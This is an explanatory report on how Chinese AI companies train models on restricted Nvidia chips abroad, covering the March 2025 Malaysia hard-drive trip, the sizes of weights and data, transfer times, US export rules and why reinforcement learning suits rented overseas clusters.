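# Moving model weights and hardware abroad: how Chinese AI teams train on restricted chips overseas

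## Background: weights, chips and the March 2025 trip to Malaysia

Some Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) companies train their models outside China, in data centres with Nvidia chips that US export rules bar from sale in China. They rent the chips, move their training data to the site and bring the trained model home as a file. The file contains the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the file can run the model or train it further. Companies can send data and weights over the internet, but at least one has flown them on hard drives.

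That case dates from March 2025. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal that June, describes it and is still the fullest public account of such a trip.

### The March 2025 trip

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying a suitcase with 15 hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer that Huang and Lin do not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers, planning to build the model there and take it back to China.

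Before the flight, the company's engineers spent more than eight weeks in China optimising the data sets and adjusting the training program, because they knew major changes would be hard to make once the data had left the country.

The company had used the same data centre in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, Nvidia and its vendors began to audit the end users of AI chips more strictly, and the data centre's operator asked its Chinese customer to work through a Malaysian entity instead. Both companies thought this might draw less scrutiny. The customer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. This time, the engineers split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs.

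They took training data abroad and went home with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the model's parameters, or weights.

Huang and Lin do not identify the model or the exact type of chip used in the run, and they do not mention reinforcement learning, the training method that later discussion of overseas sites often focuses on. Their account draws on people involved in the planning and on a corporate registry document. Other outlets repeated the story within days and credited the Journal, so their articles are not independent evidence of the trip.

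The retellings also introduced the word "smuggling" to describe carrying the drives. Huang and Lin use "smuggle" for moving AI hardware into China through third countries, which people in the industry told them had become more difficult. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* applied the word to the drives, but its first sentence added that the companies were doing this "without technically breaking" the US controls. The full heading of the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* also includes "Smuggled Data". This is an entry in a database of AI incidents, and its summary is labelled "AI generated". The entry classes the case as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm but nobody has reported any. The word partly fits, because the engineers did try to pass customs without attracting attention, but neither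 Huang and Lin nor Tom's Hardware names a law that they broke by carrying the drives.

It was also unclear whether the rental broke a US rule. Huang and Lin call the legal position "opaque" because several intermediaries usually stand between Nvidia and the Chinese user of its chips. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told them that Chinese companies' remote access to American chips had been a constant concern there. This does not establish that the access was illegal. The Trump administration warned US companies to take steps against customers who use American chips to train Chinese models, but it issued that guidance in May 2025, two months after the flight. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

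### Weights, pre-training and reinforcement learning

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. A weight is the strength of one of these connections. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes training as repeated correction. The model produces an output, an algorithm works out how the output was wrong, and the algorithm changes the weights so that the next output is a little better. A model can have a great many weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026).

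Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during and after training. A checkpoint sometimes includes the extra data needed to resume training where it stopped. Training a model takes a very large number of powerful chips, but running the finished model takes far fewer, which is why a trip abroad can be worthwhile. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, have also trained their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to two people interviewed by the Financial Times and cited in Reuters' *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* (2025). Companies that do this can then run the models on whatever chips they have in China.

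Training has stages, and two of them matter for what a team would need to carry.

Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The model learns the patterns in large amounts of text or other data by learning to predict that data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but little training in how to apply it.

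Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores each attempt (called a rollout), and the training software adjusts the weights to favor whatever scored well. The scores can reflect which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, a program often checks whether the answer is correct, so the model can make very many attempts without a person reading them. Developers also use supervised fine-tuning at this stage, which trains the model further on a chosen set of examples.

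Pre-training a new model starts from arbitrary initial values, so a team that does it abroad needs a large body of data at the site but no earlier weights. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an existing model further, so a team using it at a rented site must have that model's weights there before it starts, along with a set of tasks and a way to score the model's attempts.

The data taken to Malaysia in March 2025 looks like material for pre-training or for fine-tuning on examples. Spreadsheets, images and video clips could also form part of RL tasks, but nothing in Huang and Lin's account suggests that they did. The size of the rented cluster doesn't show which kind of training the company was doing either. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the company had about 2,400 chips. That is few compared with the numbers the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for pre-training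 leading models, but it could be enough to pre-train a smaller one.

### Why the chips matter

Training is mostly arithmetic, and an enormous amount of it. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which Nvidia built its business, suit this work because they do many calculations at the same time. Engineers measure the total in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A standard approximation for pre-training is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of one), times the number of tokens in the training data. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham apply it to LongCat 2.0, a model by the Chinese delivery company Meituan. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion at a time, and it trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. Six times 48 billion times 35 trillion is about 10²⁵ FLOP.

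A developer can do that much arithmetic with fewer fast chips or more slow ones. Slow chips are a large disadvantage in training, because the whole cluster has to exchange updates continuously, and delays or failures in one part hold up the rest. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Nvidia's GB300, from its recent Blackwell generation, delivers eight to ten times the output of the Huawei chips they compare it with in training, and three to five times the output when running a finished model. They also estimate that a pre-training run on the scale of Kimi K3 would, in theory, take about five days on 50,000 GB300s, and about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips, with a range of 33 to 146 days. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used, so they used LongCat's figure, and the gap between the two kinds of chip is more informative than either number of days.

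Chinese companies may be able to train models without Nvidia chips. Meituan said it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find the claim technically feasible. But Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, is that Chinese laboratories use domestic chips fairly often to run models and rarely to pre-train large ones. For a company in that position, renting Nvidia hardware abroad saves time and a good deal of engineering.

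### What the United States has restricted since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, began restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022. It amended the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and items for making semiconductors. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts how BIS has widened the controls since then, though not steadily. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also controlled some model weights. That May, the Trump administration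 announced that it would not enforce the rule. Throughout, the controls applied chiefly to the movement of hardware, and a Chinese company that leased chips in a third country imported none. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* therefore described such leasing as legal. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 now requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China. In the same rule, BIS makes assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements that Morrison Foerster considers contestable, so the legality of a rental like the one in March 2025 is still open to argument.

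### Whose weights are on the drive

A hard drive in a suitcase could hold weights that a Chinese team trained itself, weights that a developer published openly, or stolen weights. The files would look much alike to a customs officer, but a government's useful options are very different for each.

As far as anyone has reported, the drives that came back from Malaysia held the company's own weights. Its engineers had prepared the data and the training program, and it had paid for the computing, so there was no theft to prosecute. A US official might object to the use of restricted chips, and the place to act on that is the data centre, through rules about who may rent there and know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a provider finds out who a customer is and who owns it. A government could also try to control the weights as a product of those chips, but the United States has stepped back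 from doing so. The AI Diffusion Rule contained a category for certain model weights, but BIS never enforced the rule and formally removed the category in November 2026, as BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms.

Open weights, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines them, are free to download, use and modify, and several Chinese developers publish theirs. Moonshot announced that it would release the full weights of Kimi K3 within days of unveiling the model, which would let other organisations host and alter it, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes. Searching luggage for published weights would be pointless because anyone can download them, and the developer cannot recall them. Altering a published model can also be very cheap. In an experiment cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026),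 Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 worth of computing. Any restriction would have to come before publication, and the US government has so far declined to impose one. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act if capabilities grew.

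Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their leading models closed. Anyone who copied those weights would have the trained model without needing the chips to train it. The main defence is the developer's own security, backed by criminal law against those who take the weights. Huang and Lin do not allege any such theft in connection with the Malaysian trip. Theft of weights also differs from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can transfer some of the stronger model's abilities without copying its weights.

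As of December 2026, no publicly documented case shows a team flying weights out of China for further training abroad. In the March 2025 account, weights travelled only on the return journey. The reports about Alibaba and ByteDance concern where the companies train. Ferreira (2026) reported in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that, according to US officials, Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds, but renting a foreign cloud does not imply that anyone flew a checkpoint abroad.

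In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models*, from November 2026, Will DePue found numerical patterns that match Blackwell chips in six models by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. The patterns identify the type of chip on which a developer created the weights, which makes it more likely, but does not prove, that the model was trained on the same type. They would presumably look the same whether the chip was in Johor or Shanghai, and so would not show where the training happened. A team that wanted to do RL on its own model in Malaysia would have to get the weights there, but it could send them over a network or, if it had already published them, download them at the data centre.

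## What the drives carry and why they are flown

Whether a team flies a file or sends it over a network depends mostly on the file's size. A finished model is small enough to send, but its training data can be many times larger, and flying the data is quicker than sending it over a slow connection.

### How large the weights are

The size of a weights file is close to the number of parameters times the space that each one takes:

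file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with one trillion parameters takes about 2 terabytes (TB), or two trillion bytes. Rounding every parameter to 8 bits halves the file to 1 TB, and rounding to 4 bits halves it again to 0.5 TB. Rounding can make the model somewhat less accurate, but it also reduces the memory, and so the number of chips, needed to run it.

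Every parameter adds to the size of the model's files, including those that are idle most of the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at once, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), but anyone who wants to run it has to copy all 2.8 trillion.

Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has the same number of parameters, and its published files can be used to check the formula. At 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters should take 1.4 TB. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size as 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. A gap of that size is normal because 4-bit formats usually store a shared scaling factor for each small group of weights, and developers often keep the more sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. This checks the formula only at 4 bits; at 16 bits, the same model would take about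 5.6 TB.

To resume an interrupted training run, a team needs both the weights and the saved state of the method that adjusts them. Most training software uses a method from the Adam family, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent corrections and one of the squares of those corrections. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves each weight and its two averages as 32-bit numbers, which takes 12 bytes per parameter. A checkpoint of a model with 166.7 billion parameters came to 2.0 TB, which matches that rate. A checkpoint with a trillion parameters would take 12 TB.

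Two other papers on checkpointing, *TierCheck* (2026) and *LLMTailor* (2026), put the total at 14 bytes or more per parameter, or at least 14 TB. The difference is a 16-bit copy of the weights, which Tao and colleagues' software rebuilds after loading. Also saving the latest set of corrections at 16 bits would bring the total to 16 TB, but a run can restart without them. Leaving out the running averages, however, can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes, according to *LLMTailor*.

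To resume the same training run at home, a team has to bring back a file six or seven times as large as the 16-bit weights.

### How large the training data is

The text used to pre-train a leading model takes up far more space than the model. The Chinese developer Z.ai pre-trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.1*. If a token averages about four bytes, that is 114 TB before compression. The closely related GLM-5.1 has 754 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 1.5 TB at 16 bits, and the text is roughly 75 times larger. Compression might shrink the text to a third of its size, or about 38 TB.

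Images and video fill drives faster. At half a megabyte per image, 80 TB holds 160 million images. The same 80 TB holds about 36,000 hours of compressed high-definition video at 5 megabits per second, a plausible rate. The drives taken to Malaysia held both images and video, which could easily account for most of the data.

The material for reinforcement learning varies much more in size. A mathematics problem with its answer takes a few kilobytes, so a million of them would fit on a memory stick. A programming task may need a working copy of a software project and everything required to run its tests. If each task takes a gigabyte, ten thousand take 10 TB, though tasks that rely on the same software can share one copy. These sizes are illustrative, but even 10 TB is well below the figure for GLM-5's text.

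### When a plane is faster than a network

Network speeds count bits and file sizes count bytes, so the sum needs a factor of eight:

transfer time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ usable bandwidth in bits per second

Usable bandwidth is what the sender really gets from one end to the other, which can be much less than the speed that the network provider advertises. *AReaL-DTE* (2026), a paper on moving weights between separate clusters during RL, analyses speeds of 0.1, 1 and 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) as a range from constrained links to fairly good ones. The same three speeds give these times:

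| What the team sends | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 GB of weights | 11 hours | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |
| 2 TB (one trillion parameters at 16 bits) | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 12 TB (resumable checkpoint of that model) | 11 days | 27 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 80 TB of training data | 74 days | 7.4 days | 18 hours |
| 4.8 petabytes (PB), or 4,800 TB | 12 years | 444 days | 44 days |

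The flight from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur takes about six hours, but the copying at each end takes longer. An ordinary portable hard drive reads at about 120 megabytes per second, roughly the speed of a 1 Gbit/s connection. Copying 80 TB from one drive at a time would therefore take more than a week and be no faster than using such a connection, so engineers have to read many drives at once to save time.

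If enough drives run in parallel for the copying and the journey to take three days altogether, flying 80 TB is faster than sending it over any connection slower than about 2.5 Gbit/s. In three days, a 1 Gbit/s connection can move 32 TB and a 100 Mbit/s connection about 3 TB. The 16-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model are smaller than either amount, so a team in a hurry would send them over the network even if its connection were poor. A resumable checkpoint of the same model is worth flying if the connection runs at 100 Mbit/s, but not at 1 Gbit/s.

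This fits Huang and Lin's report that the engineers judged flying fastest because sending such volumes over the internet "could take months". For 80 TB, that implies a usable speed of around 100 Mbit/s, which is slow for a company renting 300 servers but believable for a long international route. Tom's Hardware's retelling gave a slightly different reason, that an online transfer would take a long time to complete without attracting attention, but the Journal's article mentions suspicion only in connection with customs.

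Nobody had to fly the results home, because sending several hundred gigabytes at 100 Mbit/s would have taken about half a day. The engineers were going back anyway, so carrying the file took no extra effort.

Sending weights can take even less bandwidth when the receiver already has an earlier version. During RL, the machines that train the model must keep sending updated weights to the machines that generate rollouts. Each update is so small that most weights, once rounded to 16 bits, do not change, and the software can skip those without losing anything. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that sending only the changes, compressed, cut each transfer by a factor of about 60 to 101. At a factor of 101, an update to a 2 TB model would shrink to about 20 GB, which takes 27 minutes to send at 100 Mbit/s. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed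 RL* (2026) describes a live deployment that sent such updates over the public internet. The saving would be smaller between the first and last versions of a long run, because more of the weights change over many updates.

### 80 terabytes or 4.8 petabytes

Retellings of the Malaysian trip differ by a factor of 60 on how much data the engineers carried. Huang and Lin write that the drives, 15 for each of the four engineers, "contained 80 terabytes" of material. The plain reading is 80 TB across all 60 drives, and Zuhair also took it as a combined figure in *After Smuggling Chips, Chinese Engineers Now Sneak Hard Drives Into Malaysia*. Tom's Hardware took it as 80 TB per drive, for a total of 4.8 PB, which TechRadar's *No AI GPU, no problem* repeated. A third reading, 80 TB per engineer, would make 320 TB.

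The drives on the market at the time help to decide between them.

If the total was 80 TB, each drive held about 1.3 TB. Any 2 TB portable drive could hold that much, and those were cheap and common in 2025.

If each engineer carried 80 TB, each drive held about 5.3 TB. That was also possible, but close to the limit for pocket-sized drives. Western Digital (2024) had introduced 6 TB models the previous May, for about $180 to $230, and advertised them as the highest capacity in that format. Larger desktop and data-centre drives could easily have held 5.3 TB.

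To carry 4.8 PB on sixty drives, each had to hold 80 TB, which only a solid-state drive (SSD) could do. SSDs store data on memory chips instead of spinning disks. The hard drives Seagate (2025) described in January 2025 were much smaller: it was increasing shipments of drives of up to 32 TB with a large cloud company and had sent samples of up to 36 TB to selected customers. Solidigm (2024) had announced a 122.88 TB SSD in November 2024, when it was only supplying samples; its previous largest held 61.44 TB. By late January the new drive had "recently shipped", according to BigDATAwire's *Solidigm Celebrates World's Largest SSD with '122 Day'* (2025). Williams, in *World's largest SSD is on sale for almost $12,400*, later found it at a US retailer for $12,399. At that price, sixty would have cost about $744,000.

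The price does not rule out 4.8 PB, since a company that can rent 300 AI servers could perhaps afford it. But the team would have needed 60 units of a data-centre product that had barely reached the market, and the Journal's reporters would have had to call them hard drives. The transfer times are weaker evidence against 4.8 PB. Sending that much data in two or three months takes a steady 5 to 7 Gbit/s, and a connection that good would have been unusual for a company. The 4.8 PB figure almost certainly comes from a misreading. 320 TB is physically plausible, but nothing in the original wording supports it, and 80 TB is the number to use.

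### What "several hundred gigabytes" implies

The size formula can also be used to estimate the number of parameters from the amount of data. If "several hundred gigabytes" means 200 to 900, and nearly all of it was one set of weights, the model had 100 to 450 billion parameters at 16 bits per parameter, or 200 to 900 billion at 8 bits. At 4 bits the range would be 400 billion to 1.8 trillion, but developers more often round weights to 4 bits to run a model than to bring home a master copy.

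Those ranges are closer to upper limits than to estimates. Huang and Lin describe the data as "including" the model's parameters, so the drives may also have held test results, logs or several checkpoints. If they held a single resumable checkpoint, which takes 12 to 14 bytes per parameter, the model was much smaller, with roughly 14 to 75 billion parameters. A mid-sized or large model of 2025 would fit the description. A trillion-parameter model would fit only if the team had rounded its weights to well below 16 bits each.

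### The cost of settling everything in advance

Flying the drives shortens the transfer but adds preparation time beforehand. People involved told Huang and Lin that these trips take months of preparation. Work on the data and the training program took eight weeks or more. Sending the 80 TB would have taken less time than that at 1 Gbit/s, and not much more at 100 Mbit/s. A team with a good connection could send batches of data as it finished them and correct them later, but a team flying drives has to settle on one version before it leaves.

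Once the team has landed, errors in the training program are much easier to fix than widespread errors in the data. The program is tiny, and a colleague in Beijing can send a corrected version in seconds. But if the team finds that it damaged a large share of its video clips in processing, or filtered out material it needed, the originals it needs are still in China. Replacing even a quarter of the 80 TB would take more than 18 days at 100 Mbit/s. The alternatives are to make another flight or train on the data it already has.

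Some problems also appear only on the rented machines. A program that runs well on a few chips at home can stall or slow down on hundreds of servers, and the engineers have to find out why while the company pays the rent. Assuming each of the 300 servers held eight chips and each chip rented for $2 an hour, an idle day would cost about $115,000. At that rate, doing the eight weeks of preparation in Malaysia would have cost more than $6 million extra.

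Regular checkpoints limit the damage from a crash, since the run can restart from the last one. They may also help if the rental ends early and the team has to move. Tao and colleagues' system records where each piece of a checkpoint belongs in the whole model, so that a run can continue on a cluster with a different layout, although they did not measure such a restart. Checkpoints cannot repair faulty data, and if the fault was there from the first day, every checkpoint comes from a model that trained on it.

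## Why reinforcement learning can be done at a rented site abroad

The starting weights, tasks and scoring software for reinforcement learning (RL) can take up much less space than the tens of terabytes of data that a team may need for pre-training. Most of the time in RL also goes to generating text, and the chips that generate it need only a modest connection to the chips that train the model.

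### One cycle of reinforcement learning

An RL run repeats the same cycle many times. The run in *Glasseek* (2026), which trained a small model to search the web, had 100 rounds of updates. DeepSeek's models go through thousands, according to the company's report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

Engineers start by loading the model's weights onto the chips. Large systems usually use one group of chips to generate rollouts and another to train the model, while smaller ones switch the same chips between the two jobs.

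The generating chips then produce several answers to each task. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics and programming tasks per round, or 4,096 rollouts. A program scored each answer 1 if correct and 0 if not.

Next, the training chips adjust the weights. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek and many others use, the software compares each answer with the other answers to the same task:

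advantage = score of the answer − average score for that task

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. The update makes tokens in correct answers more likely and tokens in wrong answers less likely, with a cap on how far one update can go. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

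Finally, the training chips send the new weights to the generating chips, and the cycle starts again.

### Why generating takes longer than training

To generate a token, a chip does about 2 FLOP for every parameter the model uses, one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, because the chip uses 2 to repeat that calculation and another 4 to work backwards through the model and find how each weight should change. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it takes about 74 billion FLOP to generate a token and 222 billion to train on one.

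In measured runs, generation takes longer than training, although by this arithmetic training should take three times as long for the same tokens. In one task in *RollPacker* (2025), generation took 71% of the time, scoring 7% and training 22%. Generation's share rises with the length of the answers. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that it was 84% for a programming model and 91% for a mathematics model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% when the limit was 32,000 or higher. *TAILROLL* (2026) later reported a lower share of 62%, or 1,946 of 3,135 seconds per round, before the researchers sped generation up by a third.

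Much of the delay comes from reading memory. A chip can train on all the tokens of a finished answer at once, but it has to generate them one at a time, because each depends on those before it. For every new token, it rereads the weights from memory, along with a cache of its earlier work on that answer. According to *SortedRL* (2026), the speed of these reads usually limits generation.

According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes from memory, or about 295 operations for each byte it reads. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token, or one operation per byte, so the chip would have to work on about 295 answers at once before arithmetic became the bottleneck. The caches for that many long answers may not fit in its memory. The H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, does about a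 seventh of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic but has faster memory, and *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) rates it above the H100 for running models.

Answers also differ greatly in length. In the tests in *APRIL* (2025), more than half ended within a few thousand tokens, while a few ran close to the limit, which was 32,768 tokens for one data set. If training cannot start until the last answer is complete, many chips sit idle.

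Teams also discard much of what they generate. Jaghouar and colleagues kept sampling until they had a full batch of tasks with mixed results, and used about 4.5 times as much computing for generation as for training. Since generating a token takes a third as much computing as training on one, this implies that they generated more than a dozen tokens for every one the model trained on.

### Why this stage suits a short lease

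A team can pre-train its starting model at home or download an open one instead. Cursor, a US company that makes a code editor, built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Moonshot model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model further on code and then applying RL.

Reinforcement learning uses few tasks compared with the trillions of tokens in pre-training. DeepSeek-V3.2 learned from about 85,000 prompts in 1,800 environments, the simulated settings in which a model acts and gets feedback. INTELLECT-2 used 285,000 tasks.

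Some RL runs are short. Training the 9-billion-parameter model in *Glasseek* took two days on 32 chips. *RLAX* (2025) improved a 32-billion-parameter model in under 13 hours on 1,024 of Google's AI chips. A team can also divide a large job into smaller ones. DeepSeek used fine-tuning and RL to train specialist versions of its V4 model for different subjects, then distilled them into one model. A team could train such specialists one after another or at different sites.

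The other advantage is that servers generating answers to different tasks do not need to communicate with each other, unlike the machines in a pre-training cluster. Patel and AJ therefore argue that RL does not have to happen in one place, and they know of at least one AI laboratory that generates training data on chips that would otherwise be idle outside peak hours. A company that can rent only a few dozen servers at each of several data centres could still use them together.

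The same facts give a Chinese team a reason to do part of the work at home. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimates put Huawei's chips further behind Nvidia's in training than in running models, so a team could generate rollouts on Huawei chips in China and rent Nvidia chips only for the updates. But both sets of chips would have to calculate almost the same probabilities for every token. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) calls this rollout-training consistency. Small numerical differences can send a token through different parts of the model during generation and training. Cursor and DeepSeek both had to make their training software reuse the routes chosen during generation, even though Cursor, at least, used chips from the same maker for both. Using two makers' chips and software would probably make consistency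 harder to achieve, and doing everything on rented Nvidia chips avoids that added difficulty.

### Experiments with distant sites

Several teams have run RL across sites connected by ordinary long-distance networks.

In spring 2025, Jaghouar and colleagues at Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a central cluster while volunteers around the world generated the rollouts on their own chips. Relay servers sent each new version of the weights, 62 gigabytes (GB), to the volunteers in 14 minutes on average, or at about 590 megabits per second (Mbit/s). With the longer of the two answer lengths they tried, enough checked answers for the next round arrived 29 minutes later. Each round of training took about 21 minutes. Meanwhile, the volunteers' chips kept generating answers with slightly old weights, so the training chips were hardly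 ever idle.

In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how much distance slows reinforcement learning. They trained models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using two to six H100s in the United States for training and four to twelve older A100s in Canada for generation, connected at 0.5 to 1 Gbit/s. Sending all the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model took around 200 seconds per round. Sending only the weights that had changed, about 1% in a typical round, reduced the transfer from 15.6 GB to 202 megabytes (MB) and the sending time to about 3 seconds. Five rounds then took 5 minutes 9 seconds instead of 15 minutes 48 seconds. Their system came within 1.3% to 8.9% of the speed they calculated for the same equipment in a single data centre with a fast network.

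They also spread the generating chips for the 4-billion-parameter model over Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland, which was 13.7% slower than using Canada alone. When they sent the full weights every time, going from Canada alone to all four countries cut output by a factor of almost six.

Composer 2, unlike those models, is close in size to a leading one. Cursor used chips in three regions for its RL run and generated rollouts in the United States and Europe. After each update, the training cluster uploaded the changes to ordinary cloud storage, and every generating cluster downloaded them from there, without a direct link to the training cluster. Each update was only a few gigabytes, though the model has over a trillion parameters. Some of the other services failed during the run, but training continued.

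*ECHO-2* (2026) describes a similar design that trained models of 4 to 32 billion parameters about as well as strong existing methods did, and at a lower cost.

Distance also makes the rollouts come from older versions of the model, and the evidence on whether this does harm is mixed. Jaghouar and colleagues tested delays of up to four updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and saw no loss of reward during training. Ruan and colleagues tested their finished 4-billion-parameter model on a 2024 mathematics competition, and the score fell from 73% with a delay of one update to 67% with two and 63% with four. A team would therefore have good reason to keep the delay short, which depends on how fast it can move the weights.

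### How much data has to travel

Sending all the weights of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits each, or 1 TB, over a 10 Gbit/s connection takes

10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. *SortedRL* puts a typical round of generation for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at 15 to 20 minutes. If a round takes that long, the new weights can arrive while the chips are still generating, and the transfer costs almost no time. At 1 Gbit/s it would take 2.2 hours, and most of the chips would spend that time waiting or working with badly outdated weights.

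Sending only the changes makes the slower connection usable. Ruan and colleagues shrank their transfers by a factor of about 79. At that rate, 1 TB would become 13 GB, which takes 10 seconds to send at 10 Gbit/s, 100 seconds at 1 Gbit/s and 17 minutes at 100 Mbit/s. Composer 2's updates were smaller still. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* points out that the bandwidth a team needs also falls as the time between transfers grows, so longer rounds help too.

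The answers sent in the other direction add little traffic. If a round produces 4,096 answers of 10,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, they total about 160 MB and take about 13 seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s. Some systems also send probabilities and routing records, which increase the total.

A team that rents all its chips in one building, as the company Huang and Lin describe apparently did, needs a long-distance connection only to bring in the starting weights and send the result home.

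### Blackwell against Hopper

Nvidia's Blackwell chips improve on Hopper in all the ways that matter for generation. The figures below come from Nvidia's specifications.

| | H100 (Hopper) | H200 (Hopper) | B200 (Blackwell) | B300 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 141 GB | about 180 GB | up to 288 GB |
| Memory speed, TB per second | 3.35 | 4.8 | about 8 | about 8 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 989 | 989 | about 2,250 | about 2,250 |
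| Smallest floating-point format with fast arithmetic | 8-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit |

A model fits on fewer chips when each chip has more memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, too little for 1 TB of weights, so the model has to run across two servers. A server with eight B200s has about 1,440 GB, enough for the weights and more than 400 GB of cache. A larger cache lets the server work on more answers at once.

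A B200 has faster memory than an H100, so it can generate tokens about 2.4 times as fast when reading the weights is the bottleneck. Storing the weights at 4 bits instead of 8 halves the amount to read, which raises the theoretical gain to about 4.8 times.

Nvidia also sells Blackwell in a rack called the NVL72, which links 72 chips closely enough for them to run a model almost as one machine; a standard Hopper server links eight. Patel and AJ expect the rack's shared memory to help RL in particular, by making room for more attempts per problem, longer tasks and larger models to judge the attempts.

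In Nvidia's April 2025 results on the MLPerf industry benchmark, an NVL72 with GB200 chips produced more than three times as many tokens per chip as H200s did when running Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model. That test measured a finished model answering queries. The gain over a whole RL cycle could be smaller, because training, scoring and waiting for the longest answers also take time.

Using 4-bit numbers in RL takes skill. Cursor trained Composer 2 on Blackwell chips, using 4-bit numbers for much of the forward calculation, to match generation, and 8-bit numbers for the backward calculation. The run failed with Nvidia's standard 4-bit format, and the engineers had to change how the numbers were scaled. A faster but less exact method of division also made training fail, after about a hundred updates. A fault that appears that late could waste days on a rented cluster.

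### How much computing Chinese developers have spent on RL

The most useful published figures come from DeepSeek's paper on R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025. The paper, published in Nature that September, reports a total of about 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Most of those hours were used for RL on R1 and an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero. Both models started from DeepSeek-V3, which had taken 2.788 million H800 hours to train, according to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), so RL added only about 5% to the chip-hours already used.

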